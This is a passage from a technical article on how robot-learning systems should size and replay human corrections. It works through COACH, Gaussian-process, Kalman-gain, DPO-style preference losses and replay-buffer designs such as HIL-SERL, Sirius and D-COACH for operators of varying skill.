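If the operator keeps saying "more", H approaches 1 and the steps grow. If the operator alternates between "more" and "less", H stays near zero and the steps shrink, on the assumption that the operator is now fine-tuning around the right value. The constant c prevents learning from stopping.

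In this example, β = 0.3, c = 0.1, and H starts at 0. The operator says "more" three times, presses the wrong button once, and then says "more" again.

| Advice | H after the update | Rate α |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| +1 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| +1 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| −1 (mistake) | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| +1 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

The mistake undoes 15% of what the three right corrections achieved. At a fixed rate it would have undone a third. But this protection also means that the next right correction has less effect than the one before the mistake.

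All of this depends on whether the program updates H before or after it computes the rate. The table assumes that H is updated first, as in the COACH pseudocode in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2019). The listing from Wout and colleagues appears to compute H before updating it. In that order, the mistake would be applied at the full rate of 0.76 and the right correction after it at only 0.26, so the mechanism would amplify the mistake.

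COACH raises its rate when corrections are consistent, whether or not they are correct. A novice who says "more" ten times in a row when the right correction is "less" drives the rate up towards 1.1 and moves the action 8.7 times the distance e, compared with 4 times e if the rate had stayed at its initial 0.40. The novice can undo this fairly quickly. Once they start saying "less", H passes through zero and grows in the other direction, and twelve right corrections undo the ten wrong ones. With the shrinking Kalman gain and R = 4, it would take fourteen right corrections just to halve the error left by ten wrong ones.

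COACH also doesn't fully discount an operator who answers at random. Each piece of advice can move H by 0.3 or more, so H has an average absolute value of about a third, even though its long-run mean is zero. The rate is then around 0.45, higher than the rate for a good operator's first correction. A smaller β would reduce the noise, but H would respond more slowly to consistent advice.

### GPC: larger steps where the policy has little data

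COACH starts slowly, because H begins at zero and the first correction in any state gets a low rate. Wout and colleagues designed Gaussian Process Coach (GPC) partly to reverse this. They expected teachers to begin with coarse adjustments and refine them later, so the early steps should be the big ones. GPC represents both the policy and the prediction of the operator's advice as Gaussian processes, a type of model that gives an uncertainty with every output. The uncertainty is high in places far from any earlier data. The step for a correction in state s, when the policy has taken action a, is

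$$r = \sigma_p(s) + \sigma_h(s,a) + c_r$$

where σ_p is the policy's uncertainty about what to do in that state, σ_h is the uncertainty about what the operator would say to that action, and c_r is a small constant. The new target is the old action plus r in the direction of the advice.

The term σ_h also depends indirectly on how consistent the operator is. Repeatedly saying "more" pushes the action into values nobody has commented on, where uncertainty is still high and the steps stay large. If the operator alternates between "more" and "less", the action stays in a narrow range, where the accumulating comments reduce uncertainty and the steps become small.

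Like the Kalman gain, GPC moves an uncertain policy further, but it has no counterpart to R, the measurement noise. σ_h measures how little feedback the operator has given on that action, not how often the operator is wrong, and a larger σ_h makes the step larger. The first correction in a new state has the greatest effect, whoever gives it. That suits an experienced operator, but a novice is likely to perform worst on the first few attempts.

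Wout and colleagues tested GPC against COACH with simulated teachers who commented on 5% of time steps and were wrong 0%, 10% or 20% of the time. GPC did better at every error rate on a standard cart-and-pole balancing task. On a pendulum swing-up task, it learned faster at the start and finished about level with COACH. With 20% wrong advice on that task, GPC's average step size fell more gradually, as it should when a policy needs longer to settle. GPC also did much better on a simulated lunar landing, but that result is weak evidence about step sizes because COACH failed there due to its builders having to design features by hand in a 24-dimensional space.

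GPC also deletes old data that a new correction supersedes, which may account for some of its advantage over COACH. A separate comparison isolates the effect of the adaptive step better. On the cart-and-pole task with 10% wrong advice, Wout and colleagues ran GPC with its adaptive rate and with a fixed rate of 0.4. The adaptive version learned faster even though its steps averaged less than 0.04, under a tenth of the fixed rate, with the larger steps coming where they were needed. D-COACH, the deep-learning successor to COACH that Pérez-Dattari and colleagues describe, replaces the model H with a buffer of past corrections.

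With real people the differences mostly vanished. Four participants trained both systems, and both systems reached the maximum score on the pendulum and cart-and-pole tasks. COACH was clearly sensitive to wrong advice in the simulations, but not with these participants. Wout and colleagues suggest that people watch what a correction does and repeat it if the effect is too weak. Four participants are too few to confirm this, but if it is right, there is a limit to what adjusting the step size can achieve. If an engineer halves the gain because a novice's corrections are doubtful, the novice may make them twice as often. The cap on total movement described in the section on bias would still limit how far the policy moves in that case, unlike a smaller step alone.

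### When a push changes more than the operator meant

The corrections discussed so far each changed one number, but a real push usually changes several things at once. Someone who presses a robot arm down towards a table may also tilt the cup it is carrying. Any unintended change is an error in the correction, even if the intended change is right.

Researchers have studied this with robots that plan a path by scoring its features, such as the height above the table, the tilt of the cup and the closeness to a laptop. The numbers θ that training adjusts are then just the weights on these features. If Φ is the list of feature values along a path, the usual update compares the path after the person's push with the path the robot had planned:

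$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big[\Phi(\text{corrected path}) - \Phi(\text{planned path})\big]$$

The learning rate α is the same for every feature. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, replace it with a Kalman gain. For a single feature their gain is

$$K = \frac{mP}{m^2P + R}$$

where P is now the uncertainty about that feature's weight, including an allowance for drift, R is the noise in the person's correction, and m measures how much the feature would change along the planned path if its weight changed. When m is 1 this is the gain derived above. When the laptop is so far away that no sensible path goes near it, m is zero and so is the gain, because a push in that situation says nothing about laptops.

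Suppose the robot already has a good estimate of the laptop weight (P = 0.01) and no information about the table weight (P = 1), and the noise in the person's corrections is R = 0.25. With m = 1 for both, the gains are 0.04 and 0.8. A clumsy push that changes both features equally therefore changes the laptop weight about a twentieth as much as the table weight. The small gain keeps accidents from changing the laptop weight much, but it also limits the effect of a correction when the person is right to change that weight.

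Losey and O'Malley simulated an arm carrying coffee in 48 arrangements of laptop, table and starting position. Their simulated person moved only the worst point of the path towards where it should be, which broke the filter's assumption of random, unbiased noise. The Kalman version still learned the weights faster than the update that uses one learning rate, α, for every feature. Losey and O'Malley set α to the average of the Kalman gains at each step, so the advantage can't have come from bigger steps overall. But the corrections were biased only in that they were partial, and each one still moved the path in the right direction. The simulation therefore didn't test how well the filter learns from a person who corrects in the wrong direction.

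Their method also keeps P after training ends, so a robot working unsupervised can plan for the worst case among the plausible weights. For example, it can avoid the table if nobody made clear whether the table mattered.

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, use a cruder method that needs no variances. They assume the operator means each push to change one feature, treat the feature that changed most as the intended one, and update only that feature's weight. If a push lowers the cup by 0.3 on a normalised scale and tilts it by 0.1, the robot updates the weight for height and leaves the weight for tilt unchanged.

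The first test used a simulated person whose corrections were noisy and tended to pull the cup towards their own body. On average, this person had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight at once, and during 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time. The extra corrections undid things the robot had learned by accident. When the simulated person corrected perfectly, the two methods behaved identically.

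A study with twelve people and a real robot arm gave a more mixed result. Updating one feature at a time led to fewer updates in the wrong direction than updating all features at once, and participants reported less need to undo things. When both the height and the tilt started out wrong, the robot also learned better weights. When only the height was wrong, it kept the tilt closer to correct but learned the height less accurately. The two methods did not differ significantly in how long or how hard people pushed.

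The rule filters out side effects, but it can also filter out the intended correction. If the accidental tilt is larger than the intended drop, the robot learns only from the tilt. If a novice firmly pushes the cup the wrong way, the push changes one feature a great deal, so the rule applies the mistaken update in full.

### Scaling the update by whether the correction makes sense

A person may also correct the robot for a reason the robot cannot represent. Suppose its only feature is the distance to the table, and someone twists the arm to keep a coffee mug upright. The twist also changes the distance to the table a little, and the ordinary update treats that change as intended. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) works through an example in which the robot learned meaningless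 weights for table distance and its path began to oscillate.

Their solution is to multiply the update by q, the probability that some setting of the robot's weights can explain the correction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,q\,\big[\Phi(\text{corrected path}) - \Phi(\text{planned path})\big]$$

At q = 1 this is the ordinary update, and at q = 0 the robot keeps its old weights.

To find q, the program asks how efficient the push was. It computes the smallest push u* that would have produced the same change in the features, and compares it with the actual push u:

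$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,\big(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\big)}$$

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ sets how much the person is assumed to mind the effort. β̂ will be high for someone who wants the cup nearer the table, because they will push more or less straight down, and lower for someone with another purpose, who will push mostly in other directions. If a push of strength 4 would have been enough, an actual push of 5 gives a β̂ about nine times as high as a push of 10.

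The program still has to convert β̂ into a probability. Bobu and colleagues told people what to correct, so they knew which corrections the robot's features could explain, and they recorded how β̂ was distributed in each group. If a particular β̂ is four times as common among explainable corrections as among the others, and both kinds are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the correction is explainable is 0.8. The full value of q also depends on how well the new path fits the robot's current weights. With this scaling, the robot in the mug example hardly changed its table weight, but it learned as well as before from corrections that did concern the table.

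An operator can be right even when q is low. The person with the mug was right, but the robot learned nothing from them because it lacked the concept of "upright". Bobu and colleagues make the same point, and suggest that in collaborative work the robot could stop and ask when no setting of its weights explains the input. For a system with an inexpert operator, that is probably the best use of a low q, because an expert can then answer a question about a correction the robot would otherwise have discounted without telling anyone.

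A high q doesn't mean the operator is right either. The novice who pushes hard and straight in the wrong direction is perfectly efficient, so the misconception looks like a clear instruction. Bobu and colleagues also note that the more a robot's model can represent, the more often it will fit an input that the robot has misunderstood. A large neural network can fit nearly anything, so their test is hard to apply to the policies in the earlier sections.

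Even an efficient, well-meant correction can mislead if the program judges it alone. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, describe two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet patch on a table. The person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm away from the patch brings the arms together and squeezes the bag, and pushing the second arm relieves the squeeze. A robot that learns from each push separately infers that the person wants the bag squeezed. Their method instead scores the whole sequence by adding up how good each intermediate path would be under a candidate set of weights and subtracting the person's effort. In their experiments, users conveyed their aims better with this method than with methods that learned from each push alone or from the final path alone. An engineer who keeps a simpler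 update rule can get some of the benefit by computing the step only after the operator lets go.

### When the correction is a comparison

A takeover also indicates a preference, since the operator chose one action where the policy would have taken another. Some training methods use only this preference and ignore the distance between the two actions. The step size then depends on how sure the model should become that the operator's action is better.

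Let p be the probability the model assigns to the operator's preference, and let z = log(p/(1−p)) be its log-odds. The plain loss is −log p. Each training step on this loss raises z in proportion to 1 − p, which never reaches zero. Training repeatedly on one comparison therefore raises z without limit and pushes p toward 1, even if the operator was wrong.

Now suppose that a fraction e of the operator's preferences are the wrong way round. The *smoothed* loss allows for this by giving some weight to the opposite preference:

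$$L = -(1-e)\log p \;-\; e\log(1-p)$$

The loss's derivative with respect to z is p − (1−e), so the loss is lowest at p = 1 − e. For e = 0.2, that is a probability of 0.8, or log-odds of 1.39. If p rises above 0.8, training lowers it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training language models on pairs of answers, has variants of this kind. Conservative DPO uses the smoothed loss. Robust DPO subtracts the opposite preference instead of adding it and rescales the result:

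$$L = \frac{-(1-e)\log p \;+\; e\log(1-p)}{1-2e}$$

The two corrections act very differently on a single comparison. With e = 0.2, the upward push on z from one training step is in proportion to:

| Current p | Plain loss | Smoothed loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |

The robust loss pushes hardest, but over many comparisons the wrong preferences cancel the excess. At p = 0.8, a correct comparison pushes z up by 0.53 and a wrong one pushes it down by 1.13. If four in five comparisons are right, the average push is 0.8 × 0.53 − 0.2 × 1.13 = 0.2, the same as the plain loss would give if every comparison were right. The robust loss therefore suits a large set of comparisons in which errors are random and right answers outnumber them in every region. It is a poor choice for a small intervention buffer,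 where a wrong comparison may be the only one for its state and replaying it would move the policy towards the mistake faster than the plain loss would.

The smoothed loss is safer for corrections that the program will replay, but it counts the operator's errors twice when the operator has faced the same choice many times. If the operator was wrong in a fifth of those cases, the data already contains the disagreement, and the plain loss settles at p = 0.8. Smoothing lowers p further, to 0.68. An engineer should smooth where each state has one comparison, and reduce e where the buffer holds repeated ones.

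In DPO, the probability p also depends on a constant, again written β, that ties the new policy to the prior one:

$$z = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^{+}\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{prior}}(a^{+}\mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^{-}\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{prior}}(a^{-}\mid s)}\right]$$

where a⁺ is the operator's action and a⁻ the policy's. At β = 1, a limit of 1.39 on z means that training can make the operator's action at most four times as likely, relative to the other action, as it was under the prior policy. At β = 0.1, the same limit allows a factor of four to the tenth power, or about a million. An engineer who sets e with care and leaves β at 0.1 has put almost no limit on how far one comparison can move the policy.

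The flip rate for real takeovers may be much higher than 0.2. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, operators improved on the robot's action only 51.8% to 69.9% of the time, which puts e between 0.30 and 0.48. The smoothed loss is then lowest at log-odds between 0.84 and 0.07. With β = 1, a correction would make the operator's action 2.3 times as likely relative to the policy's own at the lower flip rate, and 1.07 times as likely at the higher.

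## Choosing what the buffers keep and how often it is replayed

A low learning rate protects the policy from a bad correction only if the program doesn't replay that correction too often. The number of replays depends on what the buffers hold, how large they are, and how often the program samples from each.

### Counting the replays

Suppose the arm with the USB plug trains with two buffers, as HIL-SERL does. Each batch has 256 examples, half from an intervention buffer of 500 corrections and half from a general buffer of 20,000 time steps, which include the same 500 corrections. The program makes 10,000 updates while the buffers stay the same size.

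The intervention buffer supplies 1.28 million examples, or 2,560 per correction. The general buffer also supplies 1.28 million, or 64 per time step. Corrections are in both buffers, so the program draws each one about 2,620 times, compared with 64 times for each of the policy's own actions. If it had sampled everything from one buffer, it would have drawn each correction and each policy action 128 times.

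If each draw closes 0.1% of the remaining distance between the policy's action and the stored one, 128 draws close 12% of it and 2,620 draws close 93%. So with the second buffer, the policy adopts the stored action almost completely instead of adjusting slightly toward it, even though the learning rate is the same.

When the two buffers share the batch equally, the program draws a correction more often than an autonomous action by a factor of

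$$1 + \frac{N}{M}$$

where N is the number of time steps in the general buffer and M the number of corrections. The factor is 41 in this example. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, people controlled the robot for about a fifth of the time, which would make it 6. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, ran HIL-SERL on five real tasks with an average human intervention rate of 54%. If that rate counts time steps, the factor is below 3. (Demonstrations stored in the intervention buffer lower all of these figures.) Each correction therefore counts most when corrections are rare, and a novice who takes over once, wrongly, in a long quiet session has an outsized effect.

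Replaying a correction pulls the policy towards the operator's action only if the system is trained to imitate corrections. HIL-SERL instead learns from corrections through its critic, so frequent replay of a bad one can teach the system that the action is bad.

### Why corrections get half the batch

HIL-SERL's second buffer exists mainly because rewards are rare. Early in training the arm almost never gets the plug into the socket, and the critic can't learn which actions lead to success until it has been trained on some successes. Suppose the system starts with 20 demonstrations of 100 steps each, with a reward only at the last step, and the arm then records 20,000 steps without succeeding. In a single buffer of 22,000 steps, a rewarded step would appear in about one batch in four. If half of each batch comes from the 2,000 demonstration steps, each batch contains 1.3 rewarded steps on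 average.

The design has also worked in later tests. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, HIL-SERL succeeded in 84% of attempts on average and 90% on USB insertion. Their own system kept HIL-SERL's learning algorithm and both buffers but replaced most of the human corrections with automatic ones, produced by following a demonstration or running a short program. It stored these in the demonstration buffer, where HIL-SERL stores human corrections. Average success rose to 90%, with people intervening at a rate of 0.8%. The corrections in the buffers evidently don't have to come from people, but the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from better corrections and how much from better timing, because the automatic system also decided when to take over.

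Intervention-weighted regression, the copying method of Mandlekar and colleagues, fills half of each batch with corrections for a different reason. Corrections make up a small share of the data, but they show how to get through the hardest parts of a task, because the operator tends to take over at its bottlenecks.

In the clearest test of the sampling rule, Mandlekar and colleagues trained policies on identical data and changed only how the program sampled it. They did this with the three datasets that one operator had collected on the simulated threading task. The table gives the success rates.

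| Method that collected the data | Corrections only (HG-DAgger) | All data, sampled evenly | All data, half corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 75% | 80% | 87% |
| Even sampling | 72% | 75% | 85% |
| Half corrections | 81% | 86% | 87% |

Giving corrections half the batch improved results by 7 and 10 points on the first two datasets, but by only 1 point on the third. Repeated runs typically varied by several points, so the 1-point gain means little. Keeping the policy's own actions also helped on every dataset. On a coffee-machine task with three operators, the method reached 88%, compared with 70% for HG-DAgger.

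Chisari and colleagues later tested the same methods with 12 people who had five minutes to get used to the controller. Intervention-weighted regression again beat HG-DAgger on all four simulated tasks, by 9 to 15 points, so its advantage doesn't seem to require experts. On a real arm, intervention-weighted regression did better on three of four tasks, while HG-DAgger did slightly better at picking up a cube.

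Their own system uses the same balance and adds the button for marking bad behaviour, which then gets zero weight. The button added 2 to 4 points on the two tasks where people seldom used it and 9 to 11 points on the two where they used it more. Less skilled users benefited most. Success depended on the quality of each person's feedback, not the amount. For a novice, such a button may help more than any adjustment to the batch.

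### Sirius: a weight for each kind of experience

In Sirius, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, divide the data more finely. They sort every time step into demonstrations, interventions, ordinary robot actions, and the robot actions just before an intervention. The program multiplies the copying loss for each example by a weight

$$w = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

where P(c) is the share of the data that belongs to kind c and P*(c) is the share the engineer wants it to have. Sirius sets the desired share to one half for interventions and zero for the steps before them. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and ordinary robot actions get whatever remains.

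The weights below are for a made-up dataset, with those of intervention-weighted regression for comparison.

| Kind of experience | Share of data | Intervention-weighted regression | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 0.56 | 1 |
| Interventions | 10% | 5 | 5 |
| Steps before an intervention | 5% | 0.56 | 0 |
| Other robot actions | 65% | 0.56 | 0.46 |

Interventions get the same weight in both methods. Unlike the other method, Sirius protects the demonstrations, which are often the most careful data available, and does not train the policy to copy what the robot did just before someone took over.

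Liu and colleagues reported success rates 8% higher than the best earlier methods in simulation and 27% higher on a real arm. The real-arm figures come from a single training run per method and 32 trials each. In simulation, success fell when they removed any one of the special weights, and it was highest when interventions had half the total weight. The policy made poor use of the corrections when they had less weight, and its training data had too little variety when they had more. But this test used data from a single round of training on two tasks, and it didn't vary the operator's skill. Half is a reasonable starting point for a competent operator, but there is no evidence that it suits a poor one.

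The zero weight covers the 15 steps before each takeover because Liu and colleagues' operator took about two seconds to react. If another operator needs four seconds, the program still copies the first half of the failure. If an operator takes over when nothing is wrong, the program discards 15 good actions. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its others, which suggests that the window often removes good actions. Losing some of them usually does little harm, since these steps are a small part of the data. The engineer should still measure each operator's reaction time before using a 15-step window.

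Liu and colleagues also ran a study with 12 students, only four of whom had operated a robot remotely before. Each practised for about ten minutes, then gave 50 demonstrations and supervised 150 attempts at a simulated nut-assembly task. Separate policies trained on each person's data had success rates from 45% to 73%. When trained on everyone's data, Sirius did better than intervention-weighted regression and unweighted copying. However, data from all 12 people produced a worse policy than the same amount of data from the best third. The weights made learning more robust to differences between people but didn't make up for weak operators.

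One reason may be that uniform sampling draws most often from whoever intervenes most. In this study, operators controlled 19% to 57% of time steps, and the average takeover lasted 7 to 24 steps, depending on the person. In a combined buffer, the busiest operator therefore supplied about three times as many corrections as the least busy, regardless of skill. A program can avoid this by sampling in stages. It first picks an operator, with probabilities based on measured reliability, then one of that person's takeovers, and then a time step within it, so that a long takeover counts no more than a short one.

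### What to delete when the buffer is full

A robot that works every day eventually fills its storage, and a large buffer also makes training slower. Liu and colleagues capped the buffer at 500 attempts, which was 15% of the data on one simulated task and 30% on the other, and compared five rules for choosing what to delete:

- the attempts with the fewest interventions
- the attempts with the most interventions
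- the oldest data
- the newest data
- data chosen at random

Deleting the attempts with the fewest interventions was the only rule that matched the results of keeping everything, and in some cases it did better. With this rule, training also reached 90% success in half as many passes through the data. The rule keeps the most corrections, as well as attempts in which something unusual happened. Deleting the oldest or the newest attempts first worked less well, probably because useful corrections arrived throughout.

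The result depends on the operator being skilled. In these experiments the person always completed the task eventually, so even an attempt with many interventions contained a successful recovery. A novice may intervene five times in one attempt because the first four interventions made things worse, and the rule would then keep data that an engineer should delete. With inexpert operators, it would be safer to count only interventions that ended in measurable progress, or to apply the rule only to successful attempts.

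### D-COACH's short memory

D-COACH, the deep-learning version of COACH, stores corrections in a buffer that holds 200 for balancing a pole on a cart and 1,000 for a car-racing game. Once the buffer is full, each new correction replaces the oldest. Each correction triggers one training step on that correction alone and another on a batch from the buffer. D-COACH also trains on a batch every ten time steps, even when the operator gives no corrections.

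Suppose the teacher corrects 60% of time steps, as the simulated teacher did at first, and each batch has 50 examples. The program then draws each correction about 58 times before deleting it. This number is the same for a buffer of 200 and a buffer of 1,000, because a larger buffer keeps a correction longer but samples it less often. Shrinking the buffer therefore makes the replays of a wrong correction end sooner, so they interfere less with later advice, but it doesn't reduce their number. That requires smaller batches or less frequent training.

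*Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* reports that D-COACH learned more with the buffer from advice that was wrong 20% of the time than it did without the buffer from perfect advice. Part of that gain may come from more training rather than from memory, because the program took at least 2.2 training steps per correction with the buffer and only one without it, at the same learning rate. The result still shows that discarding corrections after one use is wasteful, even when one in five is wrong, as long as the mistakes are random.

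### When correct advice goes stale

D-COACH needs a small buffer because advice such as "further left" can become wrong as the policy changes. It stores each piece of advice as a target action, a fixed distance e from the policy's action at the time, and keeps training the policy towards that target after the policy has moved past it.

Suppose the socket is 3 mm to the left of where the policy aims, and e is 1 mm. The operator says "left" and the program stores a target of 1 mm. After training, the policy aims at 1 mm, the operator says "left" again, and the program stores a target of 2 mm. If the policy then fits both targets equally, it aims at 1.5 mm instead of 2 mm because it is still fitting the first target, even though the advice behind that target was correct.

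If the buffer keeps every target, the operator has to say "left" ten times to bring the aim to 2.9 mm, compared with five times if it keeps only the last three targets and three times if it keeps only the newest. Smaller steps make the problem worse. At e = 0.1 mm, a program that keeps every target has moved the aim only 0.75 mm after a thousand pieces of correct advice, while one that keeps only the newest has moved it the full 3 mm after thirty.

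An engineer who saw this policy fail to respond might blame the operator, even though all of the operator's advice was right. Discounting that advice as unreliable would make the policy respond even more slowly.

A correction given by steering is less likely to become outdated. If the operator moves the plug to the socket, the recorded position is still right after the policy improves. This helps explain why deleting the oldest data worked poorly in Sirius, where people steered with a SpaceMouse, even though D-COACH relies on that rule.

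### Four remedies for stale advice

A small buffer removes old targets before they do much damage, but it also removes advice the policy still needs. A neural network trained only on recent examples tends to lose what it learned from earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. If the last 200 corrections all concern inserting the plug, the arm may get worse at picking it up. López Bosque (2021) argues in *Towards Corrective Deep Imitation Learning in Data Intensive Environments* that this trade-off limits D-COACH to tasks that need little data.

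Her alternative, BD-COACH, stores the state, the policy's action and the advice, without turning them into a target. A second neural network learns from these records to predict the operator's advice for any action in any state. When the program replays a stored state, it computes the action the current policy would take there, uses the second network to predict the advice for that action, and trains the policy on that prediction. "Left" then applies to an aim of 0 mm but not necessarily to an aim of 3 mm.

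López Bosque compared the two systems on three simulated tasks, averaging 20 training runs per condition. With simple observations, buffer size made little difference on two of the tasks. On the third, sliding a plate into a goal, D-COACH finished best with a buffer of 3,000 corrections and worst with one of 30,000. It also did badly there when e was very small, as the example above would suggest, while BD-COACH reached similar success rates at every e. The gap between the systems widened with more complex observations, which require more corrections. D-COACH's success fell by about 20%, compared with about 5% for BD-COACH on two of the tasks.

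The simulated teacher in these tests never made a mistake, so they don't show how well BD-COACH works with a poor operator. The second network, which models the operator's advice, will also learn the operator's misconceptions. If a novice consistently says "left" when the answer is "right", the network will give the same bad advice for new actions, including ones the novice never saw. Random slips should do less harm because the network averages over them. A smaller problem arises even with a good operator. BD-COACH stores nothing when the operator is silent, so the second network is never trained on an approved action and may go on predicting "left" until the policy overshoots and the operator says "right".

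GPC, the Gaussian-process method from the previous section, **overwrites** old data that a new correction supersedes, so advice about insertion doesn't push out advice about grasping. But it keeps the newest correction whether or not it is better, so a single slip by the operator can replace a good correction, which they would then have to give again.

CLIC, the method of Li and colleagues, treats each correction as defining a set of acceptable actions. In the simplest version, these are the actions closer to the operator's suggestion than to what the robot did. If the policy aimed at 0 mm and the operator's "left" suggests 1 mm, any aim more than 0.5 mm to the left is acceptable. If the policy later aims 3 mm to the left, that aim is also acceptable, so the old correction doesn't pull it back.

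Further corrections narrow the set. "Left" at 2 mm rules out aims below 2.5 mm, and "right" at 4 mm rules out aims above 3.5 mm. The acceptable aims then lie between 2.5 and 3.5 mm. The socket is in the middle of that range, although nobody gave its position.

For corrections given by steering, CLIC can use a ball around the operator's action. Its radius is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\lVert a^r - a^h \rVert$$

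where a^r is the robot's action, a^h is the operator's, and ε is a setting between 0 and 1. If the novice moves the plug 2 mm and ε is 0.5, every action within 1 mm of the novice's is acceptable. A novice who is 0.8 mm off has still given useful information, because the right action is in the set. As ε approaches 1, the ball shrinks to a point and the method becomes ordinary copying.

Li and colleagues prove that combining the sets leads to the correct action if, among other conditions, every set contains at least one correct action. A push in the wrong direction breaks this condition. If the operator wrongly says "right" at 2 mm, the acceptable aims must be both short of 1.5 mm and beyond 2.5 mm, which is impossible. CLIC therefore gives the sets soft edges, so that an action outside a set becomes less likely but not impossible, and other corrections can outweigh the mistake. Li and colleagues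 report that CLIC matched the best existing methods when the data was accurate and was substantially more robust when feedback was noisy or gave only a direction. The proof covers repeated corrections in a single state. A real robot rarely sees the same state twice, so the method depends on the network to generalize each set to similar states.

CLIC handles imprecision better than misconceptions. If the novice always corrects in the wrong direction, the sets are consistent and converge on the wrong action.

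### Deleting a correction leaves its effect in the policy

Deleting a wrong correction from the buffer stops it from being replayed but doesn't reverse the training steps already taken on it. If 2,620 draws moved the policy 93% of the way to a bad action, the policy stays there until other examples move it back, and there may be none if nobody corrects that state again.

Deleting a mistaken correction may also leave copies behind. HIL-SERL puts each correction in both buffers, so the engineer has to delete it from both. The problem is harder in systems that store the robot's own actions, because the robot may have repeated the mistake. If a mistaken twist takes 20 time steps and the arm repeats it in the next 100 attempts, the general buffer will contain 2,000 examples of the twist, all labelled as ordinary robot behaviour. Deleting the original correction leaves them in place. In BD-COACH,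 the model of the advice has also learned from the mistake.

Sirius avoids part of this problem because its published procedure trains a newly initialised policy on the buffer's current contents each round. A deleted correction therefore has no direct effect on the next policy, but it can still have an indirect effect if the buffer contains robot actions that the old policy took because of it. To remove those actions, the engineer needs to know which policy version was running at each recorded time step.

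### Early corrections get the most replays

The count at the start of this section assumed that all 500 corrections were in the buffer from the beginning. In practice they arrive one by one, so the first ones initially share the buffer with few others. Suppose the program makes 20 updates after each new correction, again drawing 128 examples from the intervention buffer for each update. After the same 10,000 updates, the earliest corrections will have been replayed far more often than the latest ones.

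| Correction | Draws with 20 updates per correction | Draws with 1 update per correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 5,900 | 300 |
| 250th | 1,800 | 90 |
| 450th | 280 | 14 |

In both columns the program has drawn the 50th correction about 21 times as often as the 450th, but the policy absorbs the 50th to different degrees. If each draw again closes 0.1% of the distance, the 50th correction moves the policy 26% of the way at one update per correction and more than 99% at twenty. At twenty updates per correction, the policy has fitted the early corrections almost exactly before most of the later ones arrive.

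In reinforcement learning, this tendency to overfit early experience is called primacy bias. It is a particular problem with a novice, whose first corrections are probably the worst. The gain for later corrections should fall if the operator's quality stays the same (see the previous section), but primacy bias gives early data more influence even when the operator is improving.

One remedy is to reset some or all of the network's weights from time to time, keep the buffer, and retrain. After a full reset with all 500 corrections in place, the program draws them equally often. The policy will still relearn any mistakes left in the buffer. It also performs badly until retraining catches up, so on a real arm the engineer should reset and retrain offline while the old policy keeps running.

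Another option is to train only after collecting many corrections. Mandlekar and colleagues tested this with one operator, who gave the same number of corrections either in three rounds, with retraining between them, or all at once. The results did not differ significantly on the threading task. On the longer coffee-machine task, collecting everything at once lowered success by about 7%, probably because the first policy never reached some of the states where later ones failed. For a short task, then, delaying training until the novice has had some practice may reduce success very little.

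### Choosing which examples to replay

Programs can also select individual examples. According to Lin and colleagues, E2HiL does this to get more out of expensive human interventions. It chooses examples by their estimated effect on the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over actions. An engineer could use such an estimate to notice corrections that would suddenly concentrate the probability on one action or spread it much more widely.

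However, a good correction and a confident mistake in the same unfamiliar state could change the entropy by similar amounts, so an effect on entropy isn't evidence that a correction is right. With an inexpert operator, this kind of selection needs a separate measure of quality, such as the operator's reliability at that stage of the task.

### Setting the buffers, in order

The first decision is what to store, because the engineer can't recover information the program never recorded. Each correction should include the state, the robot's action, the operator's action or advice, the operator's identity, the takeover it belongs to and the policy version. CLIC and BD-COACH can't use the data later if the robot's action is missing, and the engineer needs the operator's identity to give less weight to an operator who turns out to be unreliable. Corrections that look doubtful are worth keeping in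 an archive that the program doesn't train on, since an expert may later approve them.

How long the program should train on a correction depends on the form of the correction. Targets made from relative advice should expire quickly, unless the system uses one of the methods that keep old advice valid. Corrections given by steering can stay in the buffer until something changes, such as the gripper, the socket or the operator's understanding of the task. If a novice learns halfway through that they had been turning the plug the wrong way, the engineer should remove the turning corrections from before that point and keep the carrying corrections.

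Drawing half of each batch from the intervention buffer is a sensible start for a reliable operator. For a weaker one, the engineer can choose how many times each correction should be replayed and set the share to match. In the example with 500 corrections, 223 draws of each gave a gain of 0.2. Staying near that number over 10,000 updates means drawing only 5 of the 256 examples in each batch from the intervention buffer. The buffer then adds little, since drawing from a single buffer would already replay each correction 128 times.

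The alternative is to leave the share at half and make about 850 updates instead of 10,000, which gives the same number of draws. The policy then also learns less from everything else, including the demonstrations. If neither option is acceptable, the program can store the blended target described in the previous section, and the number of updates can then depend on what the rest of the training needs.

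## Varying how closely the policy imitates the operator from state to state

A correction's influence also depends on the imitation weight, w, which balances copying the operator against following the critic. The simplest systems use the same w in every state, which works badly when the operator is a novice who carries the USB plug well but struggles to insert it.

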